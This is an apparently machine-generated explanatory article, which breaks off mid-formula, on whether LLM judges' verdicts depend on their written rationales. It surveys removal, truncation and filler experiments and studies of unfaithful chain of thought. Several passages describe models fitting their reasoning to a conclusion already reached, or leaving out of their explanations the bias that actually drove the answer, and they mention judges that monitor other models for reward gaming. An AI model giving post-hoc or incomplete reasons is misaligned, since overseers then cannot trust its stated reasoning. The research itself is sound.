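# Does an AI judge's score depend on its written rationale?

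## How a judge produces a rationale and a score

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another output, usually an answer from another language model. The judge receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict, which is either a score for one answer or a choice between two. Most judges also write a rationale, the stated reasons for the verdict. If a rationale says that Answer A miscalculates a discount and the verdict favors Answer B, the judge may have picked B because of that sentence, or it might have picked B without it. The output would look the same in both cases.

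Developers use judges at nearly every stage of building an AI model. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from Meta for training judges, lists uses in giving rewards during training, checking answers while a model is running, and producing final benchmark scores. Judges can also monitor other models. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which weaker models inspect the reasoning of other models to catch harmful outputs or attempts to game a reward.

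A generative reward model is a judge that writes text before or with its verdict, and whose verdict is used as a training reward. Older reward models produced a number and no text. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup for open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question comes with a list of weighted criteria. For each criterion, the judge reads the question and the answer, writes a short critique, and returns "true" or "false". The reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The critiques are not part of this calculation, so they can affect training only by changing a verdict.

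### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built judges for mathematics directly on this mechanism. Their verifier reads a problem, a proposed solution and the question of whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". Write *x* for everything the judge receives. The score is then

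p(Yes | x).

In the other version the verifier first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, *r*, and the score becomes

p(Yes | x, r).

The probability is now conditional on both the judged text and the rationale *r*, so the rationale can affect the score. But the formula does not require the model to use *r*.

The order of the rationale and the score matters because a token cannot influence the tokens before it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, reproduce an early and popular judging prompt that asked for two scores on one line and an explanation on the next, so the explanation could not influence the scores. They also wrote a prompt that asks for the explanation first, and several groups have since compared the two orders experimentally.

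Some judges give two verdicts. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small open-weight judges for a single character and then let them keep writing. When a judge opened with a verdict letter, its later reasoning reached the other answer in up to 5.5% of cases, depending on the model, but could not change the opening letter. The software that processes the judge's output determines which verdict counts. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers, computes its headline figure from the probabilities of a single token, while many other evaluations search the finished text for a decision. Anyone who claims that the verdict does or does not depend on the rationale therefore has to specify which verdict they mean.

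### Two routes to the verdict

The judged text can affect the verdict by two causal routes. In the first, the text affects the rationale, which then affects the verdict. For example, the judge reads the answers and writes down an error, and the written error lowers the score. In the second, the text affects the verdict directly. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, call this second route a bypass. They studied question answering, where a model writes out its reasoning (a "chain of thought") before an answer, and much of the causal evidence comes from that setting rather than from judges. The same two routes exist for judges, with the rationale in place of the chain of thought and the verdict in place of the answer, but the sizes of the effects may differ.

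When a judge writes its rationale first, the rationale can influence the verdict, but the answers being judged can still influence it directly. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that although the reasoning comes before the answer, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". The paper calls reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is already settled. A conclusion can be settled before the model writes it. Once a judge has processed both answers, its internal state may make one verdict nearly certain whatever text comes next. That state also shapes the rationale, so the rationale and verdict will match, and the match will look exactly as it would if the rationale had led to the verdict.

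Something of this kind seems to happen in question answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions whose correct answers must be opposite. When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the hemispheres and answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked the reverse, it still answered "No" in 126 of 200, and in the example the paper prints, it dropped the hemisphere argument and argued that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of such contradictions ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer. They think it more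 likely that the models already lean toward "No" and fit their reasoning to it, since the models sometimes keep the same facts for one wording and alter them for the other. These models are older and were not acting as judges, but the possibility is hard to dismiss for judges, which also choose between two options and show fixed leanings, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

### Thinking before the rationale

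Many current models write a reasoning draft first, which makes the order of the printed text even less informative. Xiong and colleagues divide the output of these models into a thinking draft, an optional explanation, and the final answer. A judge built on such a model works through the two answers in its draft, then writes a rationale for the user, then prints the score. The rationale still comes before the score, as an explanation-first prompt requires, but the draft may already have ended with "B is better". In that case, the rationale reports a decision the judge has already made.

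*Think-J* (2025), a project on training judges, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes a long reasoning process and then an explanation that summarizes it. The project removed the long part and used the summaries as example reasoning for its own judge. That judge therefore learned to reason from text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after reaching a conclusion. J1's judge writes thought tokens and then a verdict, with no separate explanation, so the thoughts are its only rationale. Its training rewards only the verdict.

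Outsiders often cannot inspect the first stage. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they receive from its Claude models is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many models omit even the summary by default. According to the developer guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's models do not show their reasoning tokens through the API. A user of such a judge can read the displayed rationale but cannot see whether the model had already decided on a score before writing it.

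Displayed reasons may still affect the answer when a thinking stage comes first. Xiong and colleagues edited the concluding lines of thinking drafts and had six open reasoning models answer from them, once immediately and once after writing an unconstrained explanation. The explanations often added further reasoning, and the final answers often differed from the draft's conclusion. The task was again multiple-choice question answering, so the result leaves open whether a judge's rationale is post-hoc when it follows a thinking stage, and only a test on the judge in question can settle that.

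Such tests are harder to run on these models. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, included a condition in which the judge had ten tokens to give a one-word verdict. Models that always think first spent all ten on reasoning and never reached a verdict. Developers who go back to judges that skip the thinking would give up some accuracy, since *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that thinking judges are more accurate than non-thinking ones. This gain suggests that the thinking affects verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the displayed text that comes after also does.

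### Dependence, agreement, soundness, completeness

People who call a rationale "faithful" or "good" may mean any of four properties, and a judge can have any one of them without the other three. The judge chooses Answer A in all of the invented cases below.

A verdict shows *dependence* on its rationale if a different rationale would have led to a different verdict, with everything else the judge reads held fixed. A verdict can depend on a rationale that is false, favours the other answer, and omits what decided the verdict. Suppose a judge tends to print the letter of whichever answer its rationale mentioned last. It writes, falsely, that A misspells a name, concludes that "B is better than A", and prints A, without mentioning this tendency. If the conclusion is reworded to "A is worse than B", the judge prints B.

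*Agreement* means that the rationale, read as an argument, supports the verdict. This is easy to achieve even when the verdict doesn't depend on the rationale. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, which in this case is A. It can write that A wins because its dates are accurate, even though they are wrong. The rationale supports the verdict, but the judge would have chosen A whatever it had written. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this property critique–verdict consistency and check it by asking a stronger model whether the critique supports the verdict.

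*Soundness* requires the stated reasons to be true and relevant to the quality of the answer. A judge that always picks the answer shown first can still meet this requirement. It might correctly write that answer A, shown first, gets a sum wrong and that B does not, and then pick A. These reasons are sound, but they favour B, had no effect on the choice, and leave out the position of the answers.

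The last property, *completeness*, holds when the rationale names the factors that moved the verdict. Suppose a label credits answer A to a famous author, and the judge always picks the labelled answer. The judge writes that the label counts against A and that B should win, then picks A. This rationale is complete because it names the label, even though the label is irrelevant to quality, the rationale counts it against A, and the judge would have picked A whatever it wrote.

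Real judges will rarely be such pure cases, but published measures differ in which property they detect. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score the rationales of generative reward models for soundness, coverage and decision support. Their soundness is close to soundness as defined here, and their decision support is close to agreement. Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the issues that ought to matter in comparing the two answers, whereas completeness concerns the issues that did matter to this judge. A rationale could list every flaw in both answers and earn full marks for coverage without mentioning the label that determined the judge's decision.

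For anyone who reads rationales to find bias, the most worrying failure is a rationale that leaves out something that influenced the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found model explanations that hid the influence of social bias on answers, again in question answering. But an incomplete rationale can still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, then looked at chains of thought that never mentioned the professor. Those chains still carried part of the hint's effect on the answer, in every combination of three small models and three datasets. Zaman and Srivastava argue, rightly it seems, that an omission doesn't prove the written reasoning had no effect.

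### Measuring dependence

Dependence is the property that bears most directly on whether the rationale caused the score, and it has a simple measure. Let *v* be the verdict the judge gave, *r* its rationale and *r′* a replacement. Then

dependence = p(v | x, r) − p(v | x, r′).

The input *x* is the same in both terms. If the judge has a separate thinking stage, that text must also stay the same, or the difference will combine the effects of the displayed rationale and the thinking. Since the model's probabilities are a fixed function of the text in its context, any difference comes from swapping the rationale.

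All the numbers in this example are invented. Notebooks cost $4 each, with 25% off an order of ten or more, and the question is what twelve cost. Answer A correctly has 12 × 4 = 48, but it gives a quarter of 48 as 14 and ends with $34. Answer B has no errors and ends with $36. Two judges write the same rationale, word for word: "A gets the discount wrong, since a quarter of 48 is 12, so B is better." An experimenter then records each judge's probability of choosing B with each of three different texts in the rationale's place.

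| Text before the verdict | First judge, probability of choosing B | Second judge, probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rationale | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No rationale | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Altered rationale, which puts the slip in B | 0.20 | 0.92 |

For the first judge, dependence is 0.25 when the rationale is replaced with an empty space and 0.75 when it is replaced with the altered text. Both the direct route and the rationale affect the judge's choice, since it still leans toward B with no rationale but reverses its choice when given a false one. An experimenter who only counted changed choices would miss the drop from 0.95 to 0.70 when the rationale is removed, because the judge picks B either way. Dependence also varies with the replacement, so a dependence score means little unless the experimenter reports which replacement they used.

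The second judge barely responds to the text, with differences of 0.01 and 0.03, but that doesn't make its rationale a fabrication. The slip in A may well have moved the judge by the direct route. In that case the rationale is sound, supports the verdict and names the real cause, even though the judge didn't need it to reach the verdict. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, makes this distinction explicitly. Changing the written text tests whether the text affects the answer, not whether it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. The two judges' output is identical, so a reader couldn't use it to tell them apart.

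The "no rationale" row needs some caution. Villuri and colleagues looked at 924 pairs on which small Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict, and inferred one anyway from the probabilities of the first token. When they swapped the order of the answers, this forced verdict flipped on 89.7% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its text first. Nearly all of the forced flips came from choosing whichever answer appeared first. A figure like 0.70 might therefore reflect B's position in the prompt, so the experimenter should run the test in both orders before interpreting it.

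Actual verifiers do show some dependence. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues average their verifier's score over 32 sampled rationales because different rationales for the same solution can lead to different probabilities of "Yes". They also include a real case much like the notebooks example, in which a solution applies a discount to one streaming service instead of two. A conventional reward model, which writes no rationale, gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. The verifier that wrote rationales identified the error and gave it 0.0015. But the two models were trained separately, so the comparison cannot show how much the second model's score depended on its rationale. Testing that would require removing the rationale from the same verifier and scoring the solution again.

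The answers being judged often contain reasoning of their own, and the literature calls both this and the judge's reasoning "chain of thought". Confusing the two can spoil any of these measurements. The line "a quarter of 48 is 14" belongs to Answer A and is therefore part of *x*. Correcting it may shift the verdict by either route, so the shift measures the judge's sensitivity to the answer. Measuring the score's dependence on the rationale requires changing the judge's own sentence about the discount. The two kinds of reasoning are easiest to confuse when the judge is a monitor, because the text it evaluates is then another model's chain of thought.

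## Removing the rationale or placing it after the score

The easiest way to test whether an AI judge's score depends on its written rationale is to change the output format. An experimenter can tell the judge to give no reasons, or to give them after the verdict, when they can no longer influence it. Neither change requires access to the judge's internal workings. Researchers have tried both on actual judges, so we don't have to extrapolate from question answering.

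### One judge, three formats

Zhang, Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their judges did the grading task described earlier, marking criteria for medical and scientific answers true or false. In the critique-first format, the judge filled in the "explanation" field and then the "criteria_met" field. The verdict-first format swapped the two fields, and the verdict-only format required the judge to leave the explanation empty.

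Two models served as judges: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Each judge supplied the rewards for training two smaller models in both medicine and science, for a total of eight settings. The researchers measured the quality of the judges' verdicts on a fixed set of answers saved from the training runs. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of three stronger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models, not with people.

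Moving the critique to the end mostly didn't reduce accuracy, and the verdict-first format was the most accurate of the three in five of the eight settings. If writing the critique helped the judge reach the right verdict, accuracy should have fallen. The judge also gave credit more readily in the verdict-first format than in the critique-first one, both when the answer deserved it and when it didn't.

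The researchers measured stability in two ways. When they gave the judge each case five times, the verdicts matched most often in the verdict-only format. When they added an instruction to be strict about evidence or to be lenient, the verdict-first format kept the most verdicts unchanged in seven of eight settings.

### Agreement without influence

The same experiment included the consistency check described earlier, with GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger model. The check passed a "true" verdict only if the critique supported every required part of the criterion, and a "false" verdict only if the critique identified at least one part as missing or wrong. Critiques too vague to support either verdict failed.

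In seven of the eight settings, critiques written after the verdict agreed with it more often than critiques written before it. A critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the verdict depends on the critique.

Critiques agree with verdicts more often when the verdict comes first because the judge then draws the critique from p(r | x, v), conditioned on the verdict *v*, and language models are good at continuing a text consistently. When the critique comes first, the judge has to reach a verdict that fits it, and sometimes the answer being judged favors a different one. A mismatch in that format is therefore a sign of the direct route, in which the answer affects the verdict without going through the critique. The prompts may also have contributed, since the verdict-first prompt asked for a "brief justification" and a short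 text has fewer chances to contradict itself. That would explain part of the higher agreement, but it wouldn't mean that the critique influenced the verdict.

### Training on the verdicts

The verdicts in this study also served as rewards in a training method called GRPO, which here sampled eight answers to each question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Zhang, Li and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the trained models on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons of the three formats. The verdict-first format had the best mean score in 12 of the comparisons, including two ties.

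The results behind that total differ greatly between the judges. Verdict-first was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons with the small Qwen judge, but in four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. The gaps between the formats also differed in size. On one science test, a model trained with the small judge scored 0.302 with critique-first rewards, 0.340 with verdict-only rewards and 0.346 with verdict-first rewards, and repeated runs varied by only a few thousandths. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the same model scored 0.334, 0.332 and 0.334, respectively.

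Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. If they are right, the small judge's verdicts depended on its critiques and were worse as a result. The pattern fits this explanation, but nobody edited a critique to see whether the verdict changed with it. A further run, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both judge and trainee, gives little support to the verdict-first format. Verdict-first beat critique-first on three of four tests, but by at most 0.009, and lost the fourth by 0.035, so critique-first had the higher average. The 12 wins therefore don't show that judges in general do better when they decide first and explain later.

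### Judges told to skip the explanation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested removing the rationale on a wider range of judges. Thirteen models compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, first with a prompt that asked for a detailed explanation followed by a verdict, and later with one that asked for only the verdict. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the main score is the share of pairs on which the verdict did not reverse when the answers were swapped, so lower is better. The answers in the easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard pairs all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only subtly.

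| Judge | Easy pairs, with explanation | Easy pairs, verdict only | Hard pairs, with explanation | Hard pairs, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.142 | 0.396 | 0.413 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

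Without the explanation, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Some of these changes are tiny, but most are larger than chance would produce, since ten repeated runs of two Qwen3 judges gave standard deviations below 0.003.

Feng and colleagues attribute the split on hard pairs to ability, arguing that weak judges need the explanation and strong ones can do without it. Their figures fit this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on hard pairs, yet it improved a good deal when it stopped explaining. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B went from 0.413 to 0.649. Size and general ability don't reliably predict how much a judge depends on its explanation.

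A judge can also do well on this measure without being useful, because these judges could declare ties, and one that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Ties may have affected the mathematics results. Without an explanation, twelve of thirteen judges became less consistent at mathematics on the easy pairs, but nine became more consistent on the hard pairs. Six solutions from the same capable model will often reach the same result, and a judge that doesn't have to write anything may be quicker to call them equal.

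DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they print a reply, so an instruction to output only the decision removes the displayed rationale but doesn't by itself stop the thinking. For these two models, the experiment roughly tests whether a rationale matters when it follows a thinking stage. Gemini's scores barely moved, but DeepSeek-R1's rate of inconsistent verdicts rose by about a quarter on easy pairs, so the change of format had some effect even on a model that reasons first.

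### Longer and shorter reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen3 models with their thinking stage switched off and on, using the same prompt content. The models had to pick the better of two answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with thinking off and then on.

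| Task | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

On the reasoning tasks, which include mathematics and code, thinking added roughly 20 points at every model size. The smallest model gained about as much on ordinary chat. On difficult chat, where the worse answer is often more attractive, the smallest model gained almost nothing, while the largest gained nearly 19 points. A judge apparently needs some ability before extra reasoning helps on such pairs. On safety, the gains from thinking were small at every size. A list of written criteria helped more, bringing the largest model to 95.3% without any thinking.

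Averages like these understate how many verdicts changed, because gains and losses cancel. On ordinary chat, the largest model's accuracy rose by about one point, but 2.7% of its verdicts went from wrong to right and 1.8% from right to wrong. On difficult chat, 22.5% went from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Because the judge chose between two answers, nearly all of these changes mean it picked the other answer. With thinking, it therefore chose differently in roughly one in twenty verdicts on ordinary chat and one in four on difficult chat, though random sampling will account for some of these changes.

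In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Thinking again helped mainly in mathematics and coding, while on safety and factual knowledge it made little difference and sometimes hurt performance. With thinking, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. The smallest model gained the most, but the largest gained more than the middle one.

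Three examples from the paper help explain the differences between tasks. In a mathematics question about how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50, the non-thinking judge preferred the answer with the fuller explanation, although that answer had miscounted the contribution of 49. The thinking judge worked out the count, 7 + 1 = 8, and chose correctly. In a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the thinking judge's reasoning about which option the question "should" point to led it to the wrong choice, while the non-thinking judge chose correctly. In the third example, one answer attributed Mars's red color to copper oxide instead of iron oxide. Both judges caught the error and chose the other answer, so the extra reasoning added computation without changing the choice.

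Neither of these studies removed the rationale; both compared longer written reasoning with shorter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked the non-thinking judge for "a short explanation" before its verdict, and the amount of computation reported in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* implies that its non-thinking judges also wrote far more than a single letter. The studies show that a long thinking stage often changes the verdict, particularly when the judge has something to calculate, but they don't show what a judge would decide if it wrote no rationale at all.

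### The spread of scores

Reasoning also changes how confident a score looks. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers and used its probabilities as training labels. When the model reasoned first, it usually named its preferred option in the reasoning, and then gave that option a probability close to 1. These labels were badly calibrated, meaning the model was wrong more often than its confidence implied. The researchers forced the probabilities to stay between 40 and 60 percent, and found that the model they trained behaved better and gave less extreme responses.

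*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found a similar effect in later judges. When asked for a score, a judge assigns some probability to every possible score, and the average of this distribution was usually a better guide than the single most likely score. Chain-of-thought reasoning tended to concentrate the distribution on one value, which often made the judge less accurate because the average then differed little from the most likely score.

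The uncertainty hasn't gone away in such cases. It has moved from the verdict to the choice of rationale. A judge's overall probability of choosing B is an average over all the rationales it might have written:

p(B | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(B | x, r), summed over every possible rationale r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a judge's rationales end by favouring B, and the judge then picks B with probability 0.99. The other 30% end by favouring A, and the judge then picks B with probability 0.01. The overall probability of B is 0.696. Anyone who samples a single rationale will see a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, and can't tell from the output that another sample might have favoured the other answer.

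In this example the verdict depends heavily on the rationale, since the input is the same each time and only the sampled text differs. A single confident verdict wouldn't show this, because a judge that gives B a probability of 0.99 after every rationale it writes would look just as confident, and its verdict may not depend on the text at all. Distinguishing these two kinds of judge requires sampling several rationales for the same input.

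The critique can have the opposite effect on the spread of scores across different answers. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards, so Zhang, Li and colleagues counted ties. With the small Qwen judge, the critique-first format produced the fewest ties in all four combinations of trained model and subject. Yet models trained with it were generally weaker than those trained with the verdict-first format. Some of the extra distinctions between answers were probably noise from bad critiques.

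### Why a change of format is hard to interpret

An experimenter who removes the rationale usually changes the instructions too, for example from "Explain, then decide" to "decide, and write nothing else." The formula for dependence requires the input *x*, which includes the prompt, to stay the same. A changed verdict therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge relied on its written reasons, because the new prompt may have caused the change.

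The three formats tested by Zhang, Li and colleagues offer a rough check on how much this matters. In both the verdict-first and the verdict-only format, no critique precedes the verdict, so a critique can't explain the differences between them, including those in stability. The most striking difference was in ties. When GPT-OSS-20B trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, 69.4% of pairs of answers to the same question tied in the verdict-only format, against 36.2% in the verdict-first format. With the other trained model, the figures were nearly the same, at 30.4% and 29.8%. These counts come from single training runs in which the answers themselves were changing, and GPT-OSS-20B may have reasoned before printing the verdict or the critique, so the prompt may not account for the whole gap. Still, telling a judge to justify its verdict afterwards may well change the verdict.

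Extra computation is another possible cause. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its network, which can use intermediate results from earlier passes. This could improve a verdict even if the words meant nothing. Experimenters can test for this by replacing the reasons with meaningless filler. More text does not always help, though. Feng and colleagues also had several copies of Qwen3-4B debate each pair in different roles, which adds a lot of text, and the share of inconsistent verdicts on easy pairs rose from 0.129 to 0.334.

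An unchanged verdict is no easier to interpret. In the notebooks example, a judge might write that a quarter of 48 is 12, use that sentence to identify Answer A as wrong, and choose B. If told to write nothing, it might detect the same error directly and still choose B. The removal test would then find no effect, even though the written sentence determined the verdict in the original run. This could be true of the two judges who agreed about Mars, or their rationales might never have affected their verdicts. Removing the rationale cannot distinguish these cases, because the judge may reach the same verdict without it. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to leave a rationale in place but make it support the other answer.

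## How early the score is settled

Removing the rationale shows what a judge decides without written reasons, but not when a judge that does write them reaches its decision. An experimenter can test this by keeping the prompt the same and cutting the rationale off at successive points.

This test, called truncation or early answering, starts from a finished output. The experimenter records the verdict *v*, splits the rationale into *n* sentences, and gives the model the original input again with only the first *k* sentences. The experimenter also adds a few words, such as "The better answer is", so that the model gives a verdict without writing more rationale. Repeating this for every *k* from 0 to *n*, over many cases, gives a curve *m(k)*, the share of forced verdicts that match *v*.

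Suppose the judge in the notebooks example writes three sentences: "Twelve notebooks cost $48 before the discount. A quarter of 48 is 12. Answer A takes off 14, so B is better." If the forced verdict is B from *k* = 0 onward, the judge didn't need the text to reach it. If the forced verdict changes from A to B only when the third sentence is included, the judge needed something in that sentence. It may have needed only the words "B is better", since a verdict token can copy a conclusion already written in prose, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out for judges that reason first.

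### Truncation in question answering

Lanham and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, on multiple-choice questions. Their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, whose chains of thought averaged four sentences. They summarized each curve by the area above it, which is 0 if every truncated chain already gives the final answer and grows as the model needs more of the text to reach that answer.

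| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
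| ARC Challenge (school science, harder) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. How much the same model relies on its written reasoning can therefore vary widely between tasks.

The gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its written reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the area over the curve was the second largest of the eight benchmarks. The reasoning changed many answers, but nearly as often for the worse as for the better.

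### Filler and masking

Cutting a rationale short removes both the words and the computation that comes with writing them. Replacing it with filler text removes the words but keeps the computation. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with strings of dots, ranging from none to the length of the longest chain sampled for that question. Accuracy didn't improve, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly. Extra computation alone therefore didn't help this model, but it hadn't been trained to use the dots, and a model that had might do better.

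Masking is a stricter control. The full rationale stays in place, but the experimenter blocks the attention connections that carry information from it to later tokens. The block has to cover every token after the rationale. If it covers only the verdict token, the conclusion may still reach that token through the words "Final answer:" just before it.

Both controls put the model in a situation that is rare in training, so its answer may change because the situation is unfamiliar rather than because the reasons are missing. A sensible comparison is to disturb an equally long stretch elsewhere in the input and see whether the answer changes as much.

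### Answers that stop changing

Current reasoning models write far more than four sentences, so there is more room for text that comes after the decision. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the thinking drafts of several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. None of the models was judging. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics with numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

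| Task | Forced answer never changed | Average number of changes | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 35.7% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 42.6% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 64.7% |
| Tool choice | 97.7% | 0.21 | 41.3% |

The paper's headline finding is that answers change in only 32% of queries and that the model writes another 760 tokens, on average, after the last change. The table gives a higher rate, about 43% when the four tasks are weighted equally. The headline figures seem to come from smoothed data, in which a new answer counts only if it lasts for several consecutive sentences.

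Smoothing makes sense for Datta and colleagues, who want to save computation by stopping the model early, but it discards evidence about whether the text influences the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer changed and then returned to its earlier value within three sentences about twice per draft. Random sampling doesn't explain these reversals, because the researchers always took the most probable option. If one sentence pushes the answer from C to B and a later one pushes it back, both affected it, even though the smoothed record shows a steady C.

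The last change is also visible only in hindsight, since a model on its seventh numeric answer may still produce an eighth. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the current answer would be the final one, and stopped the reasoning when the probe's confidence was high. This saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on the numeric problems reduced accuracy by roughly 4%, so the model was still correcting some answers late in its reasoning.

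It isn't clear which row of the table a judge would resemble. Picking the better of two answers seems similar to choosing a tool, where the text changed almost nothing. But if the judge has to check a sum in one of those answers, its task is closer to the numeric problems, where four in five forced answers changed at least once.

### A token limit that produced a false result

Experimenters sometimes cut reasoning short by accident. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always said to walk. Jo ran the question 210 times under five system prompts, with the thinking stage on and off.

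With thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 85% to 100%, the same range as without thinking, and no run hit the limit. In the first full run, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking had appeared to help because the rate with thinking on ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the prompt. Jo then read the 35 thinking runs that had produced no recommendation and found that 31 had hit the limit in mid-thought. They had counted as "not wrong" because they contained no answer.

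The same mistake is easy to make with judges, particularly if the software records an unfinished judgment as a tie. The judges in *SLMJury* that used up their ten tokens on thinking are an extreme case. To avoid the mistake, when a judge reached no verdict within 500 tokens, Villuri and colleagues reran it with a limit of 1,500, and they excluded the 88 outputs that still had no verdict.

### Few truncation tests on judges

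No published study seems to have truncated the rationale of an AI judge or a generative reward model after each sentence and plotted the resulting verdicts. The closest experiments report verdicts only with no rationale and with the full rationale.

Villuri and colleagues inferred one verdict from the judge's first token, which amounts to truncation at *k* = 0, and took another after the judge had written freely. The prompt had asked for a single character, so the longer text came from judges that disobeyed it and may differ from a rationale that someone requested. *SLMJury* gave judges either 10 or 8,192 tokens, with different instructions for each limit. The instructions for the 10-token limit told the judge to look only at the final answer of the solution it was grading, so a change in the verdict could come from that instruction rather than from the token limit.

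A full curve for judges would also need to correct for chance agreement, which matters less for questions with four or five options. With only two possible verdicts, a forced verdict often matches the final one by luck, and a shared preference for the answer shown first makes such matches more common. If the forced and final verdicts each favor the first answer 70% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, they will still match in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. An observed match of 79% would then be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Since forced first-token verdicts in small judges lean strongly toward the first answer, a high match at *k* = 0 might show that the judge has a position bias early and keeps it.

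### Reading and changing activations

A forced verdict shows what the model prints when interrupted. Researchers can also look for the decision inside the model. As a model processes text, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers at every token, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. In its usual form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

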